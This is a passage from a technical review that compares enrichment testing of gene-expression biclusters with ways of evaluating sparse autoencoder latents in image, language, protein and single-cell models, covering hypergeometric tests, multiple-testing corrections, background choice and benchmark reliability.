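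Chanin could not test automated interpretation or causal editing this way, because planted directions have no meaning for a language model to describe and there is no model output to edit. Korznikov and colleagues found frozen and trained SAEs to be close on both of these scores and on probing, but only probing has been tested against known features.

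## Testing gene groups for enrichment in known functions

Random groups and shuffled data give a baseline, but they come from the same expression matrix as the groups under test. Enrichment tests use evidence from outside the matrix, usually from the Gene Ontology (GO). *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) counts about 10,000 articles a year that mention such analyses in their titles or abstracts.

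### The calculation

The test needs a background, which is the set of all genes that could have ended up in the group. Suppose the background has N genes, K of which belong to the category, and the group has n genes, k of which belong to the category. If someone drew n genes at random from the background, the probability of getting k or more members of the category would be

p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

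where the sum runs from i = k to the smaller of K and n, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution. Each term is the share of all possible groups that contain exactly i members.

For example, a category might contain 120 of 6,000 background genes, and a group of 40 genes might include 6 of those 120. A random group of 40 would include 40 × 120 / 6,000 = 0.8 on average, so this group has 7.5 times the expected number. The probability that a random group includes exactly six is 0.0001127, exactly seven is 0.0000107, and eight or more is about 0.0000009. The p-value is the probability of six or more, which is the sum of these, or about 0.000124.

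That would be strong evidence if the researcher had picked the category in advance, but researchers usually test hundreds or thousands of categories. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 1,000 categories, the corrected value is 0.124, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A seventh member would have lowered p to about 0.0000116 and the corrected value to 0.012, which is below the threshold.

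Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positives among all the tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the accepted results. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one in position j with a threshold of 0.05 × j / 1,000. The researcher finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. The first three thresholds are 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.00015, so the category in the example passes if two others have lower p-values.

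GO categories overlap heavily, so the tests are far from independent. The Westfall-Young method accounts for this by simulation. It draws many random gene groups, records each one's lowest p-value across all categories, and counts how often that p-value is at least as low as the real group's.

A p-value also depends on the size of the group. A group of 20 genes with 3 members of the category again has 7.5 times the expected number, but its p-value is about 0.007. Bora and colleagues recommend dropping categories that fail the corrected threshold and sorting the rest by strength of enrichment, because sorting by p-value favours large, generic categories. They also warn against testing rising and falling genes together. In their example, a combined test gave 82 per cent fewer significant results than separate tests. The warning applies to biclusters that include genes with an inverted pattern,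 as Cheng and Church's can.

### The standard score for biclusters

In 2006 Prelić, Bleuler and colleagues used enrichment to compare biclustering programs in *A Systematic Comparison and Evaluation of Biclustering Methods for Gene Expression Data*. They ran five published programs, their own simple reference program, Bimax, and ordinary hierarchical clustering on 2,993 yeast genes under 173 stress conditions. From each biclustering program they kept at most 100 groups, taking the largest first and skipping any that overlapped too much with those already chosen. They applied the hypergeometric test with the Westfall-Young correction and scored each program by the percentage of its groups with at least one enriched category.

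Bimax and a program called ISA scored over 90 per cent, and SAMBA scored over 80 per cent. Cheng and Church's program scored about 30 per cent, partly because its largest groups often consisted of genes whose expression hardly changed. OPSM, which searches for genes whose values follow the same order across conditions, had the best score, but it returned only 12 groups while the others returned 100.

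Other researchers adopted the percentage. *Biclustering Methods* (Oghabian, Kilpinen and colleagues, 2014) called GO enrichment one of the most widely used benchmarks of its kind and used it to compare 13 biclustering programs. Studies did not always rank the programs the same way. *Bi-Force*, which introduced a program of that name, ran its tests on nine other datasets and found that most of Bimax's groups were not enriched at strict thresholds. It also allowed groups to overlap by up to 80 per cent before removing one, whereas Prelić and colleagues had set the limit at 25 per cent.

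Padilha and Campello ran all 17 of their programs on 27 real datasets. They again kept at most 100 groups per dataset for most programs, and counted a group as enriched if its best category had a Benjamini-Hochberg corrected p-value below 0.05. These are some of the totals:

| Program | Groups | Enriched groups | Percentage enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid | 146 | 146 | 100 |
| ISA | 40 | 38 | 95 |
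| OPSM | 114 | 78 | 68 |
| SAMBA | 259 | 170 | 66 |
| LAS | 197 | 101 | 51 |
| MSSRCC | 3,680 | 1,846 | 50 |
| Cheng and Church | 2,700 | 532 | 20 |

All of Plaid's groups were enriched, but it found no groups in two of the datasets and averaged about six in each of the others. Cheng and Church's program returned 100 groups per dataset, and although most of them failed the test, it still produced more than three times as many enriched groups as Plaid. The percentage of enriched groups favours a cautious program that reports only the most obvious ones. A biologist who wants a short list to follow up may prefer such a program, but one who wants to survey everything in the data would not.

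The percentage is also biased against small groups. In the earlier example, two genes that both belong to the 120-gene category have a p-value of about 0.0004. This is the lowest p-value a pair can have in that category, yet it fails the Bonferroni correction over 1,000 categories. Padilha and Campello found that many of the groups from Cheng and Church's program that failed the test were small. Some were probably chance patterns, but the test could not have confirmed the smallest even if they were real.

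When Padilha and Campello compared programs by their p-values instead, OPSM, SAMBA and LAS ranked highest, although all three had unremarkable percentages. Some of OPSM's groups had p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰, but these groups usually covered only two to four conditions. An enrichment test uses only the genes in a bicluster, so its result doesn't depend on which conditions the bicluster includes or how many.

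The way Padilha and Campello selected runs also raised some of the scores. They ran programs with no random element once on each dataset, but ran the others 30 times and kept the run with the highest percentage of enriched groups. They then reported that same percentage as the result, which is a form of double dipping. If a program's runs averaged 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 30 would typically reach about 70 per cent.

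A gene group without an enriched category is not necessarily wrong, because the program may have discovered a real pathway that is missing from GO.

### Random groups that pass

Gupta, Rao and Kumar (2011), in *Discovery of error-tolerant biclusters from noisy gene expression data*, measured what percentage of random groups would count as enriched. They ran their own program, which allows some entries of a bicluster to break the pattern, with two settings on each of two yeast datasets. They kept up to 500 groups from each of the four analyses, most with six genes or fewer. They tested every group against 2,652 GO categories and took its lowest p-value, without correcting for the number of categories. They then repeated the test on 1,000 collections of random groups with the same sizes.

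At a threshold of 0.05, most of the random collections had a higher percentage of enriched groups than the real collection (660, 660, 797 and 886 of the 1,000 in the four analyses). At 0.01, at most 76 of the 1,000 did in any analysis, and at 0.001 none did.

The test fails at 0.05 because it takes the lowest of 2,652 uncorrected p-values. With the background of 4,684 genes that Gupta and colleagues used, a group of three gets a p-value below 0.05 if just one of its genes belongs to a category of 79 genes or fewer. Nearly every gene with a reasonably specific annotation belongs to a category that small, so nearly every group passes. Random groups may even be more likely to pass, because unrelated genes belong to more different categories, and each category is another chance at a low p-value.

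At a cutoff of 0.001, one member is no longer enough, except in the very smallest categories. A group of three usually needs two genes from the same category, and that category can have no more than about 85 genes. In one analysis, 83 per cent of real groups passed, compared with an average of about 36 per cent of random groups. The gap is good evidence that the program finds related genes, but the 83 per cent alone would have made that evidence look much stronger than it is.

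Gupta and colleagues also compared each real group with 1,000 random groups of the same size, scoring each group by its lowest p-value across all categories. This corrects for the number of categories in much the same way as the Westfall-Young method, because the random groups have just as many chances to get a low p-value.

In a separate test, they shuffled each gene's values across conditions and ran the program again. It found 42 groups in the shuffled data, all of them pairs, and more than 150,000 in the real data at either setting. The program evidently responds to correlation between genes, but this result doesn't show that the correlations reflect shared functions.

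### The wrong background

A gene that the experiment could not detect cannot enter a group, so it does not belong in the background. If only 3,000 of the 6,000 genes in the earlier example were active in the tissue, including all 120 members of the category, a random group of 40 would contain 1.6 members on average, and the p-value for six would be about 0.0045. Using all 6,000 genes as the background made the p-value nearly 37 times too small. A group of liver genes, for instance, will look enriched for liver functions if the background includes genes that are silent in the liver.

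The choice of background genes can greatly change real results. Bora and colleagues tested genes that responded to a drug in leukaemia cells and found 207 significant pathways with a background of detected genes. When they used all known genes instead, another 601 pathways became significant. They suggest restricting the background to genes above a detection limit, such as an average of ten sequencing reads per sample.

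Few published studies report using an appropriate background list. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 235 enrichment analyses in 186 articles from a random sample of open-access articles published in 2019. Of the 197 analyses that needed a background list, only 8 described an appropriate one, though some of the others may have used a suitable list without saying so. About 43 per cent of the analyses did not report correcting for multiple tests, and only 15 per cent were free of major faults. In a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, quality had almost no relation to journal rank or citation count.

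Omitting the correction for multiple testing matters as much for random gene lists as it did for Gupta and colleagues' small groups. Bora and colleagues drew 1,000 random genes at a time and tested each list against Reactome, a catalogue of pathways. On average, 10.4 pathways per list were significant at the 0.01 level without correction, and 0.02 with it.

Software can also introduce errors that a user would not notice. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) reports that some programs silently drop unannotated genes from the background, which makes it too small and hides real enrichment. Correcting this raised the average number of significant categories by 31 to 94 per cent in most of the paper's comparisons. There is a case for leaving these genes out, since an unannotated gene may belong to the category without anyone knowing, but the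 user should at least be aware of the choice.

Some programs also omit categories that share no genes with the group when they count the tests, which makes the correction for multiple testing too weak. The problem was worse for lists of fewer than 500 genes, and most biclusters are smaller than that. In simulations, fixing it made the accepted results more reliable but made the test miss more real ones. The program clusterProfiler had both faults when Ziemann and colleagues tested it. Padilha and Campello had used an earlier version. It is hard to say how fixing both faults would change their percentages, because the two shift the p-values in opposite directions.

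### Correlated genes and the choice of null hypothesis

The hypergeometric test treats genes as independent draws, but a biclustering program selects genes because they vary together. If six genes in a category always rise and fall together, a program that picks up any of them will tend to pick up all six. The test counts them as six separate pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one.

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) examined this assumption in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*. They studied a more common use of enrichment tests, in which researchers compare two sets of samples, such as tumours and healthy tissue, and test the list of genes whose expression differs. A p-value describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment. Under the urn model, repeating it means drawing new genes and measuring them in the same patients, whereas a biologist would measure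 the same genes in new patients. Because the genes are correlated, the urn model can give p-values that are far too small.

They also separate two null hypotheses that researchers often confuse. The self-contained null is that no gene in the category differs between the two sets of samples, and the competitive null is that the category's genes differ no more often than other genes. A self-contained test is usually more powerful, because one gene that differs is enough to make its null false. But so many genes differ between tumours and healthy tissue that almost every category may be significant in a self-contained test. A competitive test supports a stronger claim, because the category has to stand out from the other genes. The hypergeometric test is competitive. In the breast cancer study described earlier, the conventional survival test that most random signatures passed was self-contained,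 while the comparison with random signatures was competitive.

One way to preserve the correlations between genes is to shuffle the sample labels, which assigns "tumour" and "healthy" to patients at random but keeps each patient's expression values together. Shuffling also changes the null hypothesis to one in which no gene differs between the groups. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that the method performs poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group. With three tumour and three healthy samples, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot be below 0.05. With seven of each, there are 3,432 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0003, which is still too high to be significant after a Bonferroni correction over 1,000 categories.

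CAMERA, which Wu and Smyth published in 2012, adjusts for correlation without shuffling. It gives each gene a score for how much it differs between conditions, and compares the average score inside the category with the average outside. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the statistic as

t = δ / (s × √(V/m + 1/(M − m)))

V = 1 + (m − 1)r

where δ is the adjusted difference between the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, m is the number of genes in the category, M is the number of all genes, and r is the average correlation between the scores inside the category. If r is zero then V is 1, and the formula treats the genes as independent. For a category of 100 genes with an average correlation of only 0.05, V is 5.95. The average of these 100 genes is then as uncertain as that of 17 independent ones, and a t of 4 falls to about 1.6 when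 the category is a small part of the genome.

The adjustment can also hide true categories. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a standard method had reported both a true category and a false one caused by a technical effect of gene length. CAMERA removed the false category in all seven, but also missed the true one in two. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, the manual for the software that contains CAMERA, describes a compromise in which the user sets the correlation to 0.01 for every category. This tends to rank biologically interpretable categories higher, but according to the manual, CAMERA strictly controls errors only when it estimates the correlation from the data. With 100 genes, the preset value gives a V of 1.99, about a third of the correct value if the true correlation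 is 0.05.

CAMERA cannot be applied directly to biclusters, because a bicluster comes from a search for correlated genes and there are usually no two conditions to compare. The warning still applies. A low hypergeometric p-value shows that the group's genes are not a random draw with respect to the category, but not that new samples would produce the same group.

### Uneven, outdated and circular annotations

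Biologists have studied some genes much more than others, and well-studied genes have more annotations. Suppose that all 120 members of the category are among the 3,000 best-studied genes, and that a program tends to choose its groups from those 3,000, perhaps because they are more active and easier to measure. The calculation is then the same as for a wrong background. Six members in a group of 40 should have a p-value of about 0.0045, but the test would give 0.00012. Comparing the group with random groups whose genes have similar numbers of annotations would remove the advantage that comes from choosing well-studied genes.

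The choice of catalogue also affects which functions appear enriched. de Oliveira, dos Santos and Feltes (2026), in *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis*, note that some tools repeatedly return generic functions such as metabolism and the cell cycle. One reason is that larger categories are more likely to be significant, and KEGG, a popular catalogue of pathways, has larger categories on average than GO. Generic results also allow selective reporting. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* found 40 published studies that had tested the predicted targets of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. Several of these studies discussed a few appealing GO categories, and their readers were unlikely to know that hundreds of others were equally enriched.

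Old annotations can make a real group look meaningless. One tool in de Oliveira and colleagues' table still relies on a database last updated in 2010, and another relies on one from 2017. Gene names also change. Bora and colleagues cite a laboratory chip released in 2016. Eight years later, 14.4 per cent of its gene names had changed, so enrichment software would no longer recognise the old ones. Permanent identifiers solve the naming problem, and reporting the catalogue version at least lets others repeat the analysis. Wijesooriya and colleagues found that the version was reported in only 18 of the 235 analyses they audited.

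Annotations are not always independent of expression data. Oghabian and colleagues also scored biclusters against TiGER, a database of tissue-specific genes compiled by analysing expression across 30 types of human tissue. A program that groups genes by their expression in different tissues should agree with a list made in the same way. Such agreement shows that the pattern recurs in other measurements, but it provides little information about what the genes do. GO has a milder form of this problem, because some of its annotations are based on expression patterns. Researchers can exclude those annotations because GO records the evidence for each one.

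Prelić and colleagues also compared their biclusters with networks that biologists had built from other kinds of data. One was a map of known physical interactions between yeast proteins. For each bicluster, they counted the pairs of genes with no path between them on the map and compared the count with those of 1,000 random groups of the same size. All of SAMBA's groups had significantly more unconnected pairs than random groups, although over 80 per cent of them were enriched in GO categories. Cheng and Church's program, which had the lowest GO score of those named above, did much better. About half of its groups had significantly fewer unconnected pairs than random groups, and about a quarter had significantly more. Prelić and colleagues attribute the unclear results to gaps in the map, since nobody had tested every pair of proteins. But the gaps affect random groups too, so they can explain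 SAMBA's result only if biologists had tested the proteins in its groups less often than others.

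## Testing network features against labelled concepts and written explanations

Networks have no equivalent of the Gene Ontology (GO), and a list of what each latent does in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) would help little with another. Researchers label the inputs instead. If a latent fires mainly on photographs that people have tagged "giraffe", "giraffe" is a reasonable name for it. These labels are like descriptions of the columns (conditions) of an expression matrix, whereas GO describes the rows (genes). The closest genomic counterpart is the finding that most conditions in Cheng and Church's lymphoma bicluster were samples of one leukaemia.

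Sometimes people have tagged the inputs in advance. Otherwise, a language model can describe the inputs that activate a latent. For networks trained on proteins or cells, biologists' catalogues can supply the labels.

### Matching latents to labelled concepts

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bird photographs have the label "striped belly", and that a latent fires on 80 photographs, 60 of them striped. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of striped birds it catches, is 60/100 = 0.6. The F1 score combines the two:

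F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

Unlike the p-value of an enrichment test, F1 does not correct for chance. A latent that fires on every photograph has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. If half of the birds were striped, this useless latent would score 0.67, the same as the good one in the example.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used F1 to match latents to concepts in two image collections. CUB has photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, two networks that turn an image into a vector, and counted a latent as firing when its activation was above zero.

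The simplest rule, one-to-one matching, gives each concept the latent with the highest F1. In this version, two concepts may share a latent. The rule does badly when several latents each cover part of a concept. Suppose 100 photographs are striped. Latent A fires on 50 photographs, 45 of them striped, and latent B fires on 45 others, 40 of them striped. Their F1 scores are 0.60 and 0.55. If a photograph counts as striped whenever either latent fires, the pair picks out 95 photographs, 85 of them striped, and has an F1 of 0.87.

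Klotz and colleagues therefore also built small teams of latents. Their procedure picks the best latent for a concept, sets aside the labelled images it covers, and looks for the latent that best fits the rest. It stops at a fixed number of latents, usually three, or earlier if F1 no longer improves. Teams beat single latents for every SAE design tested.

A larger SAE has more latents, so more of them will match a concept by chance. The scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with the number of latents. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, which serves the same purpose as comparing a gene group with random groups of equal size. For one SAE design on COCO, with up to ten latents per concept, the trained SAE outscored the untrained one by 0.34 with 256 latents and by 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten latents that scored best individually gave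 margins of only 0.08 and 0.16, because adding latents also adds false alarms.

They then tested whether various scores could tell trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. The matching scores dropped clearly in both controls. Three established scores did worse:

- The MonoSemanticity score measures how much the images that activate a latent resemble each other. It barely changed on either dataset.
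- The Feature Monosemanticity Score relies on a predictor that relates latents to labels. It separated trained SAEs from the controls on COCO but not on CUB.
- CKNNA measures whether images that were close together before encoding stay close together afterwards. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones, probably because random projections tend to preserve distances.

The two monosemanticity scores rate individual latents, so averaging them over a whole SAE may not be a fair test of the scores. An untrained SAE is also an easy baseline to beat. Klotz and colleagues did not include the partly frozen SAEs described earlier, which came much closer to matching fully trained SAEs on language models.

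### When a label matches for the wrong reason

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. The four images that most strongly activated one latent matched to the COCO label "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball, so the latent probably responds to tennis.

To detect such confounders, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one concept changed. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images that differed in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differed in whether one kind of object was present. A group of latents scores +1 if it switches on when its concept appears or off when its concept disappears, and −1 for the opposite response. The average score was close to zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations.

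SAEs that matched the labels better did not consistently respond more strongly to the edits. On CUB, larger TopK SAEs matched the labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, an SAE's matching score was almost unrelated to its response when teams of latents were matched to concepts, and negatively related when single latents were. One likely reason is that a larger SAE has more latents for things that appear alongside a concept.

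The edits also affected latents that should not have reacted. Teams of latents matched to an attribute that had not changed switched on or off in about 21 per cent of cases on the bird images and about 12 per cent on COCO. One case in five is a substantial error rate for a test of selectivity, although Klotz and colleagues call this low. Imperfect edits may explain part of it, since people who checked a sample of bird edits that had passed an automatic filter rejected about a tenth of them.

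### How reliable the standard scores are

For language models, many researchers rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin's audit, whose results on planted features appear above, also measured how much each score varies by chance. It ran every test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

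2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of estimating s from five runs.

Chanin also made two damaged versions of an SAE. The first kept the encoder but shuffled the output directions, so each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the output. The second had random weights and about as many active latents per token as the original.

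| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.012 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.016 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.031 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

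(The reliable differences come from a larger SAE, and the other columns from a shortened version of the tests.)

Shuffling the directions did not change the scores from either kind of probing or from automated interpretation, because these scores depend only on when latents fire. A latent can therefore have an excellent description even if what it adds to the network is unrelated to that description. Enrichment tests are similarly limited because they don't take into account the conditions in a bicluster.

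The last two scores collapsed when Chanin damaged the SAE, so they would pass a sanity check like the one Klotz and colleagues used, but both did badly in the tests on planted features. Distinguishing a trained SAE from a broken one is a minimum requirement, and a score that meets it may still be unable to rank two working SAEs.

Researchers usually need to rank working SAEs, but most scores failed at this when Chanin compared four close variants of one SAE design, trained with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than the noise from seeds and checkpoints. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, two are settings of sae-probes, and one is based on causal editing. The best variant also depended on the score used, with an average rank correlation between scores of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs.

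Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. It works like ordinary sparse probing, but uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the probe's settings by cross-validation. An SAE with random weights scored 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the intact SAE, so most of the intact SAE's score did not require any learned latents.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Labelled datasets exist only for concepts that someone has thought to label. Automated interpretation avoids this limit by having a language model propose the concept. In SAEBench, the procedure has four steps:

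1. Choose 1,000 latents at random and collect the passages of text that activate each one most strongly.
2. Show the passages to a language model, which writes a description of what the latent responds to.
3. Give the description to a second language model, together with new passages, and ask which of them should activate the latent.
4. Compare the predictions with the latent's actual activations. The score is the level of agreement.

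In an enrichment test, curators write the GO categories before anyone sees the gene group, so a researcher who tests 1,000 categories can correct for 1,000 hypotheses. A language model that describes a latent is given the activations first and can then generate any description. Nobody can count the descriptions it might have generated, so researchers can't make the same correction.

Scoring the description on new text largely solves this problem. Suppose the top passages for a latent happen to mention rivers, although the latent responds to something else. The description "rivers" fits those passages perfectly but will do no better than chance on new ones. Because the description is fixed before it is scored on new passages, each latent contributes one hypothesis, however many descriptions the model could have written. A researcher who screens 1,000 latents then has 1,000 tests to correct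 for. Scoring several descriptions on the same new passages and reporting the best removes this protection, and is a form of double dipping.

Testing on new text does not fix a badly chosen comparison, however. For example, a latent might fire only on tenancy contracts but have the vague description "legal text". The second model uses that description to judge which passages activate the latent, given ten that do and ten random ones that do not. If one random passage in 100 is legal, the vague description gets about 19.9 of the 20 right, almost the same as a precise one. If the ten inactive passages were all legal texts about other matters, it would get only 10 right. This is the wrong-background problem from enrichment testing, and it has a similar remedy, comparing the latent's passages with others that could plausibly have activated it.

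New text also does not remove a confounder that is common in all text of that kind. If balls and tennis courts appear together in the new examples as they did in the old ones, "sports ball" will still predict the latent well. The high scores on networks with random weights, described earlier, also come from text the describer has not seen, so overfitting does not explain them.

Another weakness is that the top examples may share wording as well as meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and varied k, the number of latents kept for each input. Latents active on at least half of the inputs nearly always stayed active on the paraphrase. Rare latents, active on roughly 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, stayed active 64.5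 per cent of the time when k was 32 and 49.7 per cent when k was 128. The larger k nevertheless gave better reconstructions.

Huang and colleagues trace this to the cut-off. Rare latents often barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. A description such as "complaints about late deliveries" might therefore score well on passages that resemble the top examples but poorly on the same complaint in other words. Including paraphrases among the new passages would reveal this. Some latents may respond to the wording itself, in which case the description should mention it.

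### Protein and cell models

Networks trained on biological data can be tested against catalogues of known biology. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. It compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record protein features such as binding sites and domains (sections with their own structure or function).

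Calculating recall per amino acid would have been misleading. One latent fired on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, though these domains are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere in it. This raised the latent's recall to 1. The adjusted score does not penalize a latent for firing on only a small part of a domain, so a high value does not show that the latent marks where the domain begins and ends.

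Each layer has over 4.4 million latent-concept pairs, and Simon and Zou tried each pair at five activation thresholds. Because this made so many comparisons, they split the data and required a pair to reach an F1 above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. Up to 2,548 latents per layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 of the layer's own neurons, covering at most 15 concepts.

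Comparing raw counts exaggerates the SAE's advantage, because it has 32 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. At best, about 25 per cent of latents matched a concept, compared with 14 per cent of neurons. The wider range of concepts matched by the latents is better evidence, as is a control in which Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained SAEs on the result. None of the control latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single types of amino acid. Heap and colleagues likewise found single-token latents in randomised language models. Most Swiss-Prot concepts depend on context, so a latent that only recognises one amino acid cannot match them, but a written description of such a latent could score very well.

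Splitting proteins at random does not make the two halves fully independent, because evolution produces families of similar proteins, and members of a family may fall on both sides of the split. Correlated genes pose the same kind of problem. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reduces the problem for proteins by including at most one protein from each large family of near-identical proteins.

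Single-cell models are closer still to the original gene-expression problem. Geneformer and scGPT each learned from the gene expression of about 30 million cells. Their tokens are genes, so the tokens that activate a latent most strongly form a gene list that can be tested directly against GO. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) attached GO terms to latents from Geneformer. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) later did so for every layer of both models. Kendiukhov tested the 20 genes with the highest average activation for each latent for enrichment in GO and four other databases, using a one-sided Fisher's exact test (the hypergeometric calculation) with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

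In Geneformer, 52.4 per cent of 82,525 latents had at least one significant category, and in scGPT, 31.0 per cent of 24,527 did. Twenty genes drawn at random from the right background would rarely pass a corrected test, so the latents very probably group related genes. But Kendiukhov reports no background list for these tests, no comparison with random gene lists or an untrained model, and no adjustment for correlation between genes. Correlation matters here, as it does for biclusters, because several members of one protein complex may enter a latent's top 20 together. Ordinary co-expression modules from the same cells would be enriched too, and without a comparison with those modules, the percentages don't show how much the network has added.

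Kendiukhov compared the latents with the 50 main directions of variation in each layer. Only 189 latents closely resembled one of these directions, and 14.3 per cent of those had an annotation. These latents are few and unusual, so their low annotation rate cannot serve as a baseline for the rest.

The test for cell-type enrichment was also too easy to pass. In one layer of scGPT, 99.0 per cent of latents were enriched for at least one of 56 cell types, so passing is weak evidence about any particular latent. The same problem arose when random gene signatures predicted breast cancer survival.

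A harder test gave a very different result. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. For 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off, Kendiukhov checked whether the latents that changed in Geneformer contained the factor's known targets. They did for three, and chance alone could produce two or three at a threshold of 0.05. An SAE trained on a wider range of tissues succeeded for five, but none of the original three were among them, which is also consistent with chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which genes vary together but very little about which genes control which. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the test may have missed some real responses.

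A convincing label can also fail on new organisms. The developers of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, linked one of its latents to prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested this latent on other genomes. In some, it fired cleanly on prophages, but in others it was noisy or fired in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations reached 0.680. The latent carries information about prophages, but the label "prophage detector" fits it better in some genomes than in others.

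Annotations also stop being an independent test when they are used in training. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses annotation datasets to guide the training of an SAE, and reports that the resulting latents are more biologically relevant. This training may produce more useful latents, but their agreement with the same annotations is no longer evidence that the network had organised its knowledge by those categories. Testing on new proteins would not solve this, because the categories themselves came from the annotations.

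### Latents that match nothing

In every study, many latents had no match. In ESM-2, Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20 per cent of latents across the layers. An unmatched latent may be noise, or it may represent a fragment of a listed concept, a mixture of several, or a concept that nobody has listed. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds and simple visual patterns, which people rarely label.

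Written descriptions can help with concepts that the Swiss-Prot database doesn't list. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 latents and predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and a latent's correlation depended very little on how well it matched a Swiss-Prot concept. However, the predictions were not independent of the database, because Claude also received Swiss-Prot information about the new proteins.

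Missing labels in the catalogue can lower the score of a good latent. One latent in ESM-2 fired on a particular amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. Among the proteins that activated it strongly, only one lacked the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. The apparent false positive was a missing annotation. Klotz and colleagues found similar errors in CUB, where some visibly striped birds were not labelled as striped.

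Biologists face the same uncertainty with genes that have no known function. They often infer a gene's function from the annotated genes it varies with, a method called guilt by association. Kendiukhov tried this on latents and found that 95 to 98.5 per cent of the unannotated ones in four Geneformer layers belonged to modules that also contained annotated latents. But each layer had only six to twelve modules, and these covered at least 96 per cent of all latents, so almost any latent would have passed. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and treats the result only as a sign that most unannotated latents are not random noise, but such an easy test is weak evidence even for that.

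An unmatched latent is more like an unmatched gene group than an unannotated gene. An unannotated gene certainly exists, even though we don't know what it does. The genes in an unmatched group are also real, but they may have been grouped by chance, and an unmatched latent may likewise not correspond to anything in the network.

When a gene group matches no GO term, a biologist can check why. If most of its members have no annotations, GO could not have produced a match, so the result is not evidence against the group. If the members are well studied and have unrelated functions, it is. Kendiukhov's unmatched latents could be sorted this way by counting how many of each latent's top 20 genes have annotations. Image and text datasets rarely allow this check, because a picture may be missing a label either because it lacks the concept or because the label was never on the list.

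## Resampling gene-expression data to test stability

Researchers can check the stability of a gene group even if it matches no category in the Gene Ontology. Stability is how consistently a result recurs when researchers rerun the same analysis on resampled data or from a different random starting point. Groups that arise by chance often disappear when a few samples change, so a group that recurs is more likely to reflect real structure.

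### Rerunning the analysis and matching the groups

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the procedure. The researcher makes many altered copies of the dataset, for example by leaving out some samples at random or adding noise to the measurements, and runs the same algorithm with the same settings on each copy. The researcher then matches the groups from different runs and averages their agreement.

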